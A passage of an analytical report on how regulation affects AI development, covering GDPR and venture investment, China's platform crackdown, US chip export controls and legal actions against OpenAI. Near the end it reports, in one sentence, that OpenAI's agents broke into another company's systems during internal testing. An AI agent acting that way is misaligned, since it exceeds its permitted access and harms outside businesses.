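Both times campaigners cited this research, they claimed more than it could support. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, said in *Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (November 2018) that investment had dropped by more than 50 percent since the law took effect. It relied on a first draft of the research that covered only the earliest months, when the effect was at its peak. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) reported a 26 percent fall in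 the number of deals as a fall in investment, and described it as if it had continued to the present. It also cited a transatlantic funding gap of $1.21 trillion, but counted that gap from 2015, three years before enforcement began.

### Who withdrew, and where the money went

Foreign investors withdrew more than local ones. In their 2021 summary, Jia, Jin and Wagman estimated that deals with foreign investors fell by 22.2 percent relative to the US, and deals with investors from the venture's own country by 12.1 percent. A later version of this work, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found 20.6 percent fewer deals led by American investors. The 13 percent fall for EU investors was not statistically significant.

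The estimates of how much money disappeared are much less stable. The 2021 summary reported that the average foreign deal shrank by 42 percent. In the 2025 version, the amounts in American-led deals fell by only 13 percent, and those for EU investors fell by 4.5 percent, which was again not significant. The two versions define foreign deals differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The discrepancy is still a problem for using these results in the funding argument, because a developer's ability to buy chips depends on how much money it raises.

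Some of the deals Europe lost may also have moved to the US. Garrett Johnson, an economist who reviewed this literature in *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023), points out that the US is an imperfect comparison because money moves freely between countries. Suppose the EU and the US each have 100 deals, and investors move ten from Europe to America. Europe has lost 10 percent of its deals, but comparing its 90 deals with America's 110 suggests a fall of 18 percent. But American companies that serve Europeans must also obey the law, and if that deterred their investors, the comparison misses part of the effect.

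Something else may also have happened to the European economy in 2018. The latest version of the transatlantic study, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), addresses this by adding a third comparison, between industries more and less exposed to data rules on each side of the Atlantic. A general European downturn should affect both groups. They found that financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent in the more exposed industries. This is close to the earlier estimate for American-led deals and makes a coincidence less likely. It doesn't show whether the investors spent the money elsewhere.

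### Small firms lost more than large ones

The largest claim about the GDPR concerns phone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They used a model of how people choose apps to estimate that the law reduced consumers' long-run benefit from the app market by about a third.

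Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group, omitted a key variable and probably overstated the exits. They thought other changes in the Play Store might explain the exits better. Kircher and Foerderer's study, included in Johnson's review, gives this objection some support. It compared American app start-ups with American companies that sell business software, and found only a small fall in venture deals and a small increase in closures. American app companies were less exposed to the GDPR than European ones, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but the figure of one third should be treated with caution.

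Johnson concludes that most of the research finds harm to companies, and that smaller companies suffered more. The market for vendors that supply websites with advertising and measurement tools became more concentrated as larger vendors gained share. A study of almost 700,000 companies in 61 countries also found that companies heavily exposed to Europe lost an average of 8 percent of their profits (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026, *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*). Small technology companies lost more, while large providers of IT services had no significant decline.

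One reason is that much of the cost of compliance doesn't grow in proportion to a company's size. In a survey that Johnson cites, 74 percent of small and medium-sized organizations had spent more than $100,000 to comply. A cost of $100,000 is 5 percent of a $2 million funding round and 0.001 percent of a $10 billion one. Regulators imposed the largest fines on Amazon, Meta and Google, but those companies could afford lawyers and had less reason to fear for their survival.

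This is the best evidence for the complaint, which Bryson made about OpenAI, that regulation protects incumbents. The evidence applies less well to rules that exempt small companies. The reporting duty in Biden's order, for example, began at a level of computing that no start-up could afford with its first funding round. Such a rule imposes costs on the leading companies but not on their smaller competitors until they grow enough to cross the threshold.

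### Strict rules or uncertain ones

Vinals Musquera and Brennen don't think the GDPR studies show that regulation in general discourages investment. They note that other research has found growing demand for privacy technology and small gains in consumer trust, and that nobody has a good measure of innovation. They see more consistent evidence across industries that uncertainty deters investors. Investors who can't recover their money from a project have good reason to wait until they know what the rules will be.

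It is hard to tell from the GDPR whether strictness or uncertainty drove investors away, because the law was both strict and vague. Companies did not know which uses of data the courts would accept. Many small ventures planned to copy the large platforms, but several platforms announced their plans only around the time enforcement began. Foreign investors withdrew more than local ones and knew less about how European regulators would behave, which suggests that uncertainty played a part. The timing also suggests this, because most of the fall in investment came only in 2018. The text of the law had been public since 2016, and venture funds typically plan over about ten years, so investors who objected mainly to its strictness could have withdrawn earlier.

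If uncertainty was the main cause, the effect should have faded as regulators and courts explained the law. It did shrink after six months, but it would also have shrunk if investors had only postponed their deals. Data from a longer period could help separate the two explanations, although any analysis of the years after 2019 would also have to account for the pandemic.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that investment flows towards regulated markets and that clear rules reduce uncertainty. The GDPR is a counterexample to the first claim, at least over the period that economists have measured. These studies are consistent with the second claim, which creates a difficulty for people who hope to slow AI by frightening investors. They would want official threats to remain vague, while people who want better safeguards need rules clear enough for companies to follow.

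Jia, Jin and Wagman also noticed a problem for governments that compete for capital. When one country adopts strict data rules, others may keep more investment at home, so each country can be better off with lax rules whatever the rest do. All of them might still prefer strict rules everywhere. This makes restraint harder to sustain without an agreement than in Grace's game, where the better choice sometimes depends on what the rival does.

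### China's internet platforms

Between 2020 and 2022 the Chinese government acted much more abruptly against its own technology companies. New antitrust guidelines that took effect on 7 February 2021 restricted internet platforms' exclusive contracts, acquisitions and other practices. Two months later, regulators fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about 4 percent of its sales. In October they fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan.

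Some investors expected start-ups to benefit. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *China Comes For Its Tech Giants* (2021), published shortly before the guidelines took effect, Zhou Xiang of the investment bank China Renaissance predicted that they would give start-ups more space to grow. He said venture funds had been dropping deals for fear that one of the giants would enter the same market.

Over the following year, however, monthly investments fell by 22.7 percent in industries where the big platforms had a strong presence, relative to industries where they did not, and the number of new companies fell by 17.4 percent. These figures come from *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, in which Rong, Sokol and colleagues compared 41 exposed industries with 127 others. Most of the loss was in early-stage funding. They attribute it to uncertainty about which business models the government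 would tolerate, and found no sign that investors had moved their money abroad.

Fear was probably not the only cause, because the platforms were themselves large investors. In an earlier version of the study, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (2023), Rong and colleagues record that Tencent cut its stake in the retailer JD from 17 to 2.3 percent and that ByteDance closed its strategic investment department. Venture funds also often profit by selling a start-up to a larger company, which the guidelines made harder. The baseline year was also the first year of the pandemic, when online shopping and other online activity were unusually high, so some of the later decline in platform industries may have been a return to normal.

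The government later eased the pressure and began to openly support the same companies as a source of growth and jobs, according to China Briefing's *China Signals Support for Platform Companies Amid Easing ‘Tech Crackdown’*. The legal scholar Angela Zhang had warned in *Agility Over Stability* (2021) that such policy swings create risks. An investor who has seen one reversal may expect another, so ending a crackdown may not restore the confidence it destroyed.

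### From start-ups to frontier developers

The European and Chinese studies show that at least two official acts raised regulatory risk enough to change what investors did. Both acts were broad and came with large fines, so they are weak evidence of how investors would respond to an inquiry or an informal request.

Frontier developers are probably less vulnerable than the companies in these studies. The European effect was largest for new companies seeking small sums from venture funds, though INFORMS reports some effect at every funding stage. Frontier developers raise billions from technology companies, government-owned funds and, since Anthropic's listing, the public. A venture fund that avoids a European start-up can find a similar one in America, but an investor who wants a stake in a frontier developer has very few to choose from. Europe also depended heavily on foreign money. Venture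 investment there averaged 0.2 percent of GDP a year, against 0.7 percent in the US, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. American developers have more domestic investors, who know the US government better than Californian investors knew European regulators.

European investors didn't make more deals of their own when American investors withdrew. But American investors became more willing to join deals led by a European investor, and the probability of a joint deal rose by about 37 percent, which made up for part of the loss. Both results are weak evidence about a developer that can raise money from a foreign government or the stock market.

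China offers a closer parallel in one respect, because Tencent and ByteDance had been funding other companies, much as Microsoft funded OpenAI. They cut back when the government pressured them directly. A government that wanted to reduce funding for frontier developers might therefore achieve more by acting against their corporate backers than by trying to alarm investors in general. This comparison also has limits, because companies in China have more reason to defer to the state, which Stanford SCCEI's *Do China’s Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* describes as the country's leading investor in venture capital and private equity funds.

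None of this evidence tests whether a developer with less money builds models more slowly. The sums lost were also small by the standards of frontier AI. PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment* puts the loss of American investment at $1.58 billion a year across 24 EU countries, about an eighth of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by 2024.

If the European percentages did carry over and nobody replaced the lost money, the developer in the earlier computing-budget example would lose about a month if its outside investment fell by 13 percent, as in the 2025 estimate for American-led deals. A fall of half, as the original study implies, would set it back by nearly five months.

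The GDPR also reduced computing in a way that did not depend on investors. Demirer and colleagues, whose work Johnson reviews, examined records from Microsoft's cloud service. They found that in the law's second year, European companies stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing than the comparison with American companies would predict. The law had made data more expensive to keep, so companies kept less of it and had less to process.

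## US chip export controls on Chinese developers since 2022

Since October 2022 the US government has tried to limit how much computing Chinese developers can do by restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Europe's privacy law also reduced companies' computing, but as a side effect. The US controls mainly bind companies that sell chips or run data centers, and don't require Chinese developers to test their models or report to anyone.

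In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the US needed as large a lead as possible. Officials also wanted to keep the chips from China's military. These aims differ from slowing AI progress overall, improving safeguards or increasing public accountability. By Sullivan's standard, the controls succeed if Chinese models are further behind American ones than they would have been without them, even if the American frontier moves as fast as ever.

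### From the first ban to the Hong Kong stockpile

The rules of October 2022 required a licence, which officials normally refused, to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The rules also restricted the equipment for making such chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but processed it about as fast as the banned versions. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap by basing the limits on processing power alone. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker chip better suited to running models than to training them.

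The policy has changed direction several times under President Trump. His administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump also approved sales of the far more powerful H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that in January BIS stopped presuming it would refuse a licence and began judging each application separately. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, and the government would collect a 25 percent tariff.

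Between December and May, companies sought permission to sell China 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved about 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Few of the approved chips had arrived by July. Nvidia had delivered no H200s by May, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, and a Commerce official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

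By then the Chinese government was a large part of the obstacle, because it wanted companies to depend less on American technology. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. An H200 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and developers might achieve 40 percent of that in training. In theory, the chips in Hong Kong could repeat GPT-5's training, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, in just over three days.

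Nvidia chose to stop shipping licensed chips of this generation in November and gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in one quarter. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before the halt.

### How a chip shortage slows a developer

The controls work only if each step in this chain holds:

1. Chinese developers can buy fewer advanced chips, or only worse ones.
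2. They can't make up the loss from other sources.
3. They have less computing power for experiments, for training and for serving customers.
4. Their models improve more slowly, or the same improvement costs more.

A chip shortage doesn't have to affect training first. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing and uses 40 for experiments and training and 60 to serve customers. If it loses 30 units, it can protect its next model by serving half as many customers. But it then loses revenue and learns less about how people use its models. The shortage may therefore not delay its models until a generation later, when it has less money and experience to build on.

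Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. After BIS tightened the rules again in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the change "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). These remarks are more credible than most company statements because telling Washington that its controls hurt is unlikely to get them lifted, though a company whose models are behind could also use a shortage as an excuse.

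Prices are hard to fake, which makes them useful evidence of how Chinese chips compare with Nvidia's. CNA reports that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers probably wouldn't pay this if domestic chips were just as good. But the price doesn't show how much of the scarcity Washington caused, because Beijing was also withholding 600,000 H200s.

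Estimates of national computing power also fit the first three steps. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the US had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 percent. These were only a minority of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies disclose little. American companies would probably have had more chips even without the controls, because they had more money to spend.

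### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies had a year between the first rules and the second to stock up on A800s and H800s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which surprised many American observers when it came out in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s that Nvidia had sold legally before the second rules banned them. Stockpiles delay the effect of export controls, so anyone who judged the policy by Chinese models in 2023 or 2024 was partly judging chips bought before the rules tightened.

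Smuggling is another source of chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If the method is sound, this is close to proof that developers got around the sales ban. The patterns don't show whether they smuggled the chips into China or used them in another country.

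For years, Chinese developers could probably use restricted chips legally in another country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that the export rules did not apply to renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centers built to sell computing to China.

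The rule of November 2026 addresses this trade by requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data center in the world that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 40 percent of full speed, 750 chips would take a little over seven months to train Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese model from January 2026, and about seven years to train GPT-5. The limit applies to a single data center or a linked group of them, so a company might still rent 700 chips in each of several places. However, it would have trouble combining them for one large training run.

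The investment bank Jefferies predicted that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China were less than $10 billion a year. If Jefferies is even roughly right, the earlier controls had left open a sales route several times larger than the licensed sales that Congress and the White House had spent the year arguing about.

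It is uncertain how firmly officials will enforce the new rule. Citing unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Trump approved new chip curbs three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled them. When the rule came out, BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Congressional investigators have also learned that Alibaba and ByteDance suggested edits to the conditions for H200 sales, and that Nvidia's lawyer passed the edits to the government (The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*).

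### Domestic chips and efficiency

Chinese companies can also buy domestically designed chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argues that the H200 came too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market. But they replace Nvidia's chips better for some purposes than for others. In July, officials reportedly told large companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should prefer Chinese processors for running models. The government promotes domestic chips, but evidently did not think they were ready to take over training. The US controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to prevent China from making chips that are.

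The other response is to get more capability from less computing power. Epoch AI estimates how many operations developers used to train some of their models, and combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table rounds Epoch AI's figures.

| Model | Country | Released | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
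| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about one eleventh of the computing. By a common rough estimate, the computing needed for a given score falls by a factor of three each year, so a developer with one eleventh of the computing should need more than two years to catch up. Either Moonshot, Kimi's developer, was unusually efficient, or it had help that the table doesn't show. Epoch AI calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and none of these figures include failed experiments.

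Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, has probably helped Chinese developers. It saves computing because another company has already done the training needed to produce good answers. It also ties a developer's progress to that of the stronger model, so a Chinese developer that relies on it could stay close behind American models without being able to overtake them.

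### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones. Its previous estimate was three months and 7 points. These estimates compare open models with closed ones, so they measure the gap between Chinese and US models only indirectly. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed, and OpenAI has released an open one.

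In the same data, the highest-scoring Chinese model is Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Chinese developers were at least five months behind on this measure. The comparison is rough because the margins of error are wider than the difference between the two scores.

Other tests give different estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models, even for the same Chinese model. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that it matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier on Artificial Analysis's public index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested the model itself and found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old (CAISI, 2026).

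Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. So the gap in cyber tasks was closing at about the time the gap in Epoch AI's general measure widened slightly.

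Results from cyber tasks may not carry over to other abilities, or even to harder cyber tasks. When the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits. The Decoder suggests distillation may be why. If American models refuse to write exploits for the public, a developer that trains its model on their answers has few examples to copy.

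### Two explanations for the same gap

Supporters of the controls think Chinese models would equal or nearly equal American ones if Chinese developers could buy the same chips. China has capable researchers and, at least recently, willing investors. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by July, though its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. A company valued that highly can raise money easily, so chips are a plausible bottleneck.

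Critics think the controls did little to delay China and pushed it to build its own chip industry. Trump made this argument on 20 November, when he told reporters that if the US doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves" (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)). Beijing's refusal to accept most of the H200s fits this view, since China seems to value independence more than the computing power it is giving up. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022. The controls probably strengthened that policy by giving private companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would once have rejected. Nobody has a good estimate of how much the controls sped up China's move toward self-sufficiency.

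The size of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show whether the controls worked. Suppose Chinese models are five months behind. If they would have been level without the controls, the controls caused the whole gap. If American developers would have been five months ahead anyway, because they started earlier and spent more, the controls achieved nothing. If scarcity taught Chinese developers to be more efficient, the gap might have been seven months without the controls, which would mean the controls backfired.

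Changes in the gap between US and Chinese models also don't reveal much about whether the controls work. The gap might narrow because the controls are failing, or because Chinese developers are still using stockpiled and rented chips. Distillation makes the gap even less informative, because a follower that copies the leader may stay about five months behind whether it has a tenth of the leader's computing power or half. The controls could therefore reduce China's ability to take the lead without changing the gap.

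The evidence about chips is better than the evidence about models. High prices, smuggling and the demand for rented computing all suggest that Chinese developers wanted more advanced chips than they could legally buy. This shortage very likely slowed their progress at least a little, but it is much harder to say whether the delay was weeks or a year.

The November 2026 rule could provide a clearer test, because it could cut off a large supply of computing on a known date. If it does, the price of renting computing that the rule doesn't cover should rise within months, and Chinese developers should ration access or postpone large models during 2027. If they release models on schedule with no sign of rationing, either the rule is not cutting off the supply or computing matters less than the rule's supporters believe. Beijing could make the result harder to interpret by letting in the chips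 from Hong Kong, although that would suggest that the shortage had begun to harm Chinese developers.

### What observers predicted in 2022 and 2023

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in October 2022 that the US was now actively strangling large parts of China's technology industry and meant to kill them. This was a reasonable description of the rules' ambition, but it has done badly as a forecast for AI. Four years later, Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, partly because the US government never applied the policy Allen described for long. It did not restrict rented computing until November 2026, and it began approving exports of H200 chips while its own officials were still arguing about stricter rules.

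Huang predicted the opposite in May 2023, telling the Financial Times that if China couldn't buy American chips, it would build its own. A month later Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, warned that further restrictions would permanently cost American companies the chance to compete in China. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, but their predictions have held up fairly well on sales. When Washington finally allowed the sale of a powerful chip, Beijing turned away most of the shipments. The lost business has hurt Nvidia less than Kress implied, because other customers are waiting for every advanced chip it can make.

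Huang was less right about the chips themselves. After four years of controls, Chinese alternatives still couldn't match the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's best, and buyers in China were paying more than 20 million yuan for a smuggled or diverted Blackwell server. Huang hadn't said how long China would take to build an equivalent, so his supporters can still say that it needs more time. The policy may change again before his prediction can be tested, since Trump has suggested he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)).

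## Actions against OpenAI under existing law, 2023 to 2026

Officials can also act against a developer directly instead of through its suppliers. Between 2023 and 2026, officials in Europe and the United States acted against OpenAI under laws older than ChatGPT, so they didn't have to wait for new legislation. Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR, the FTC used consumer-protection law, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their power to supervise charities.

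### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a flaw let some users see parts of other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe’s privacy* (Meyer, 2023) reported that the Garante also objected that OpenAI hadn't told people what it did with their data or identified a legal basis for training on it, that ChatGPT made false statements about people, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it.

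OpenAI had 20 days to comply or face a GDPR fine of up to €20 million. The maximum fine was more than two thirds of OpenAI's projected revenue for 2022, which was less than $30 million. OpenAI blocked users in Italy almost immediately.

The order stopped deployment in one country and left OpenAI free to train models in the United States. Only the objection about training data had much chance of affecting development, because a developer with no legal basis for using its data might have to remove some of it or retrain its models. Some people hoped the order would lead to broader action. That week Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others had called for a pause of at least six months in developing more powerful models, and the European Consumer Organisation wanted an EU-wide investigation.

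On 11 April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the ban. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to object to the use of their data in training, and added an age check. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with these changes. The evidence for this is good, because OpenAI lacked these measures before the order, officials asked for them, and it added them within a month while ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy. Without the ban, OpenAI might eventually have published a privacy notice, but probably not so soon.

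### What the ban cost Italian companies

Because the ban was sudden and applied only to Italy, economists could use it to estimate ChatGPT's value to the companies that used it. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, ran an event study of Italian shares between 31 March and 28 April. They rated industries by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or improve. They then matched Italian companies with companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry elsewhere in Europe.

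Italian companies that were more exposed to ChatGPT did about 9 percent worse than less exposed ones over the four weeks. The loss was larger for small and new companies. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that large listed companies may have gained a little because the ban held back smaller private rivals.

These figures measure harm to companies that could use the product, not to the company that made it. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so the study can't show whether the ban frightened its investors. The results do show that much of the harm falls on the country's own businesses, which may make such a ban hard for a government to sustain. Within days of the ban, Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, was complaining that the country would fall behind the rest of Europe.

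The 9 percent figure is also hard to explain by the loss of ChatGPT alone. A company worth 15 years of profits should lose only about half a percent of its value if it earns nothing for four weeks. Investors must therefore have feared a longer ban or wider restrictions, unless something else hurt these companies that April. The shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back, which Bertomeu and colleagues think may reflect lasting doubts about regulation, but an unrelated setback would have produced the same pattern. To check whether the exposed companies were simply more sensitive to bad news about Italy, they looked at the companies' shares when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for the country's debt in 2022, and found no similar fall.

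Some people also got around the ban. A 2023 study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, cited by Bertomeu and colleagues, found that Italian programmers produced less code for a few days and then recovered. Searches rose at the same time for tools such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Employees of large companies probably found it harder to get around the ban, since many corporate networks restrict such tools.

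### The fine and the Irish subsidiary

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine (about $15.6 million), the first under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, more than 400 times the fine.

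On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's appeal, annulled the fine without deciding whether the company had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban. The Irish authority recognised the subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The court held that the Garante should have sent the case to Ireland at that point because it had not yet made a final decision.

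*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), from the law firm ADVANT Nctm, says the allegations remain open and that Ireland will presumably take them up. But in *Establish, Then Escape?*, legal scholars doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If they are right, no European authority can penalise OpenAI for those parts of ChatGPT's launch. Even if Ireland fined OpenAI, the company might not pay much soon. The privacy group noyb, which campaigns for tougher enforcement, said in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6 percent of the fines it had imposed on large companies, with billions still under appeal (figure from PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*).

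The commenter who predicted in 2023 that other European countries might follow Italy was partly right. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT, and Europe's data protection authorities formed a joint task force. But according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no authority outside Italy ever issued a final decision about the launch. This is a poor result for the belief argument, because although governments showed they could take a leading AI product off the market, the industry then saw the only penalty disappear.

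OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, so the Italian case caused no visible break in its releases. It raised its next multibillion-dollar funding round in late 2024, while the Garante's case was still open. The case led to some better privacy practices within a month, but no slowdown in development that outsiders can detect.

Privacy law can affect training more directly. In 2024, Ireland's privacy authority persuaded Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts for almost a year, and went to court to make X stop training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts. Each restriction applied to one source of data, so both companies could keep training on other data.

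### The FTC complaint

On the day of the Garante's order, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit in Washington, filed a complaint with the FTC. The complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), describes GPT-4, then two weeks old, as "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, block further commercial releases of GPT-4, and make sure the company put safeguards in place. This request went much further than anything the Garante had tried, because OpenAI would have lost its best product in its home market.

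The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice counts as unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. CAIDP relied heavily on international AI principles, such as those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the United States had endorsed, and argued that these were "established public policies". The FTC may legally consider such policies, but not use them as the main basis for calling a practice unfair.

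Much of CAIDP's evidence came from OpenAI, which had published a long account of GPT-4's risks. The company had written that the model could reproduce harmful stereotypes and that its safeguards were limited and brittle. These statements acknowledged possible harm but did not show that GPT-4 had harmed consumers. A careful observer in April 2023 should therefore have thought an investigation quite possible and a ban on further releases very unlikely. The complaint also gave developers a reason to publish less about their models' risks, which would weaken accountability.

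The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI in July 2023. It asked about the company's data security and about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. No public charge or settlement seems to have followed. Four months after the investigation opened, OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo, the kind of commercial release that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the FTC to stop.

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their investments and partnerships (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). GZERO Media called the inquiry a warning shot. It may have made investors more cautious, but OpenAI still raised $6.6 billion later that year. Without the inquiry, OpenAI might have raised more or relied more on Microsoft. But the known terms of that round protected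 investors against a different risk, that OpenAI would fail to change its corporate structure.

### The FTC returns in 2026

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, an investigation it had opened that summer. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, the FTC wanted records about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to question senior executives under oath.

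The FTC had stronger grounds to investigate than in 2023. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, whereas CAIDP could mostly point to things GPT-4 might do. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had also suggested that developers should be liable if agents cause harm in cybersecurity tests the developers set up. But the hack took place during internal testing and its main victim was a business, so it doesn't fit easily under a law about consumers. It might be easier to claim that the companies misled customers about how safe their products were.

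By then President Trump had repeatedly resisted calls to slow AI down (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), which made his appointees less likely to try to restrict training. The FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). OpenAI delayed its newest model the week the FTC confirmed the investigation. The timing is weak evidence that the FTC caused the delay, because OpenAI had found serious safety problems of its own that summer and gave safety as its reason.

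### Why OpenAI needed two attorneys general

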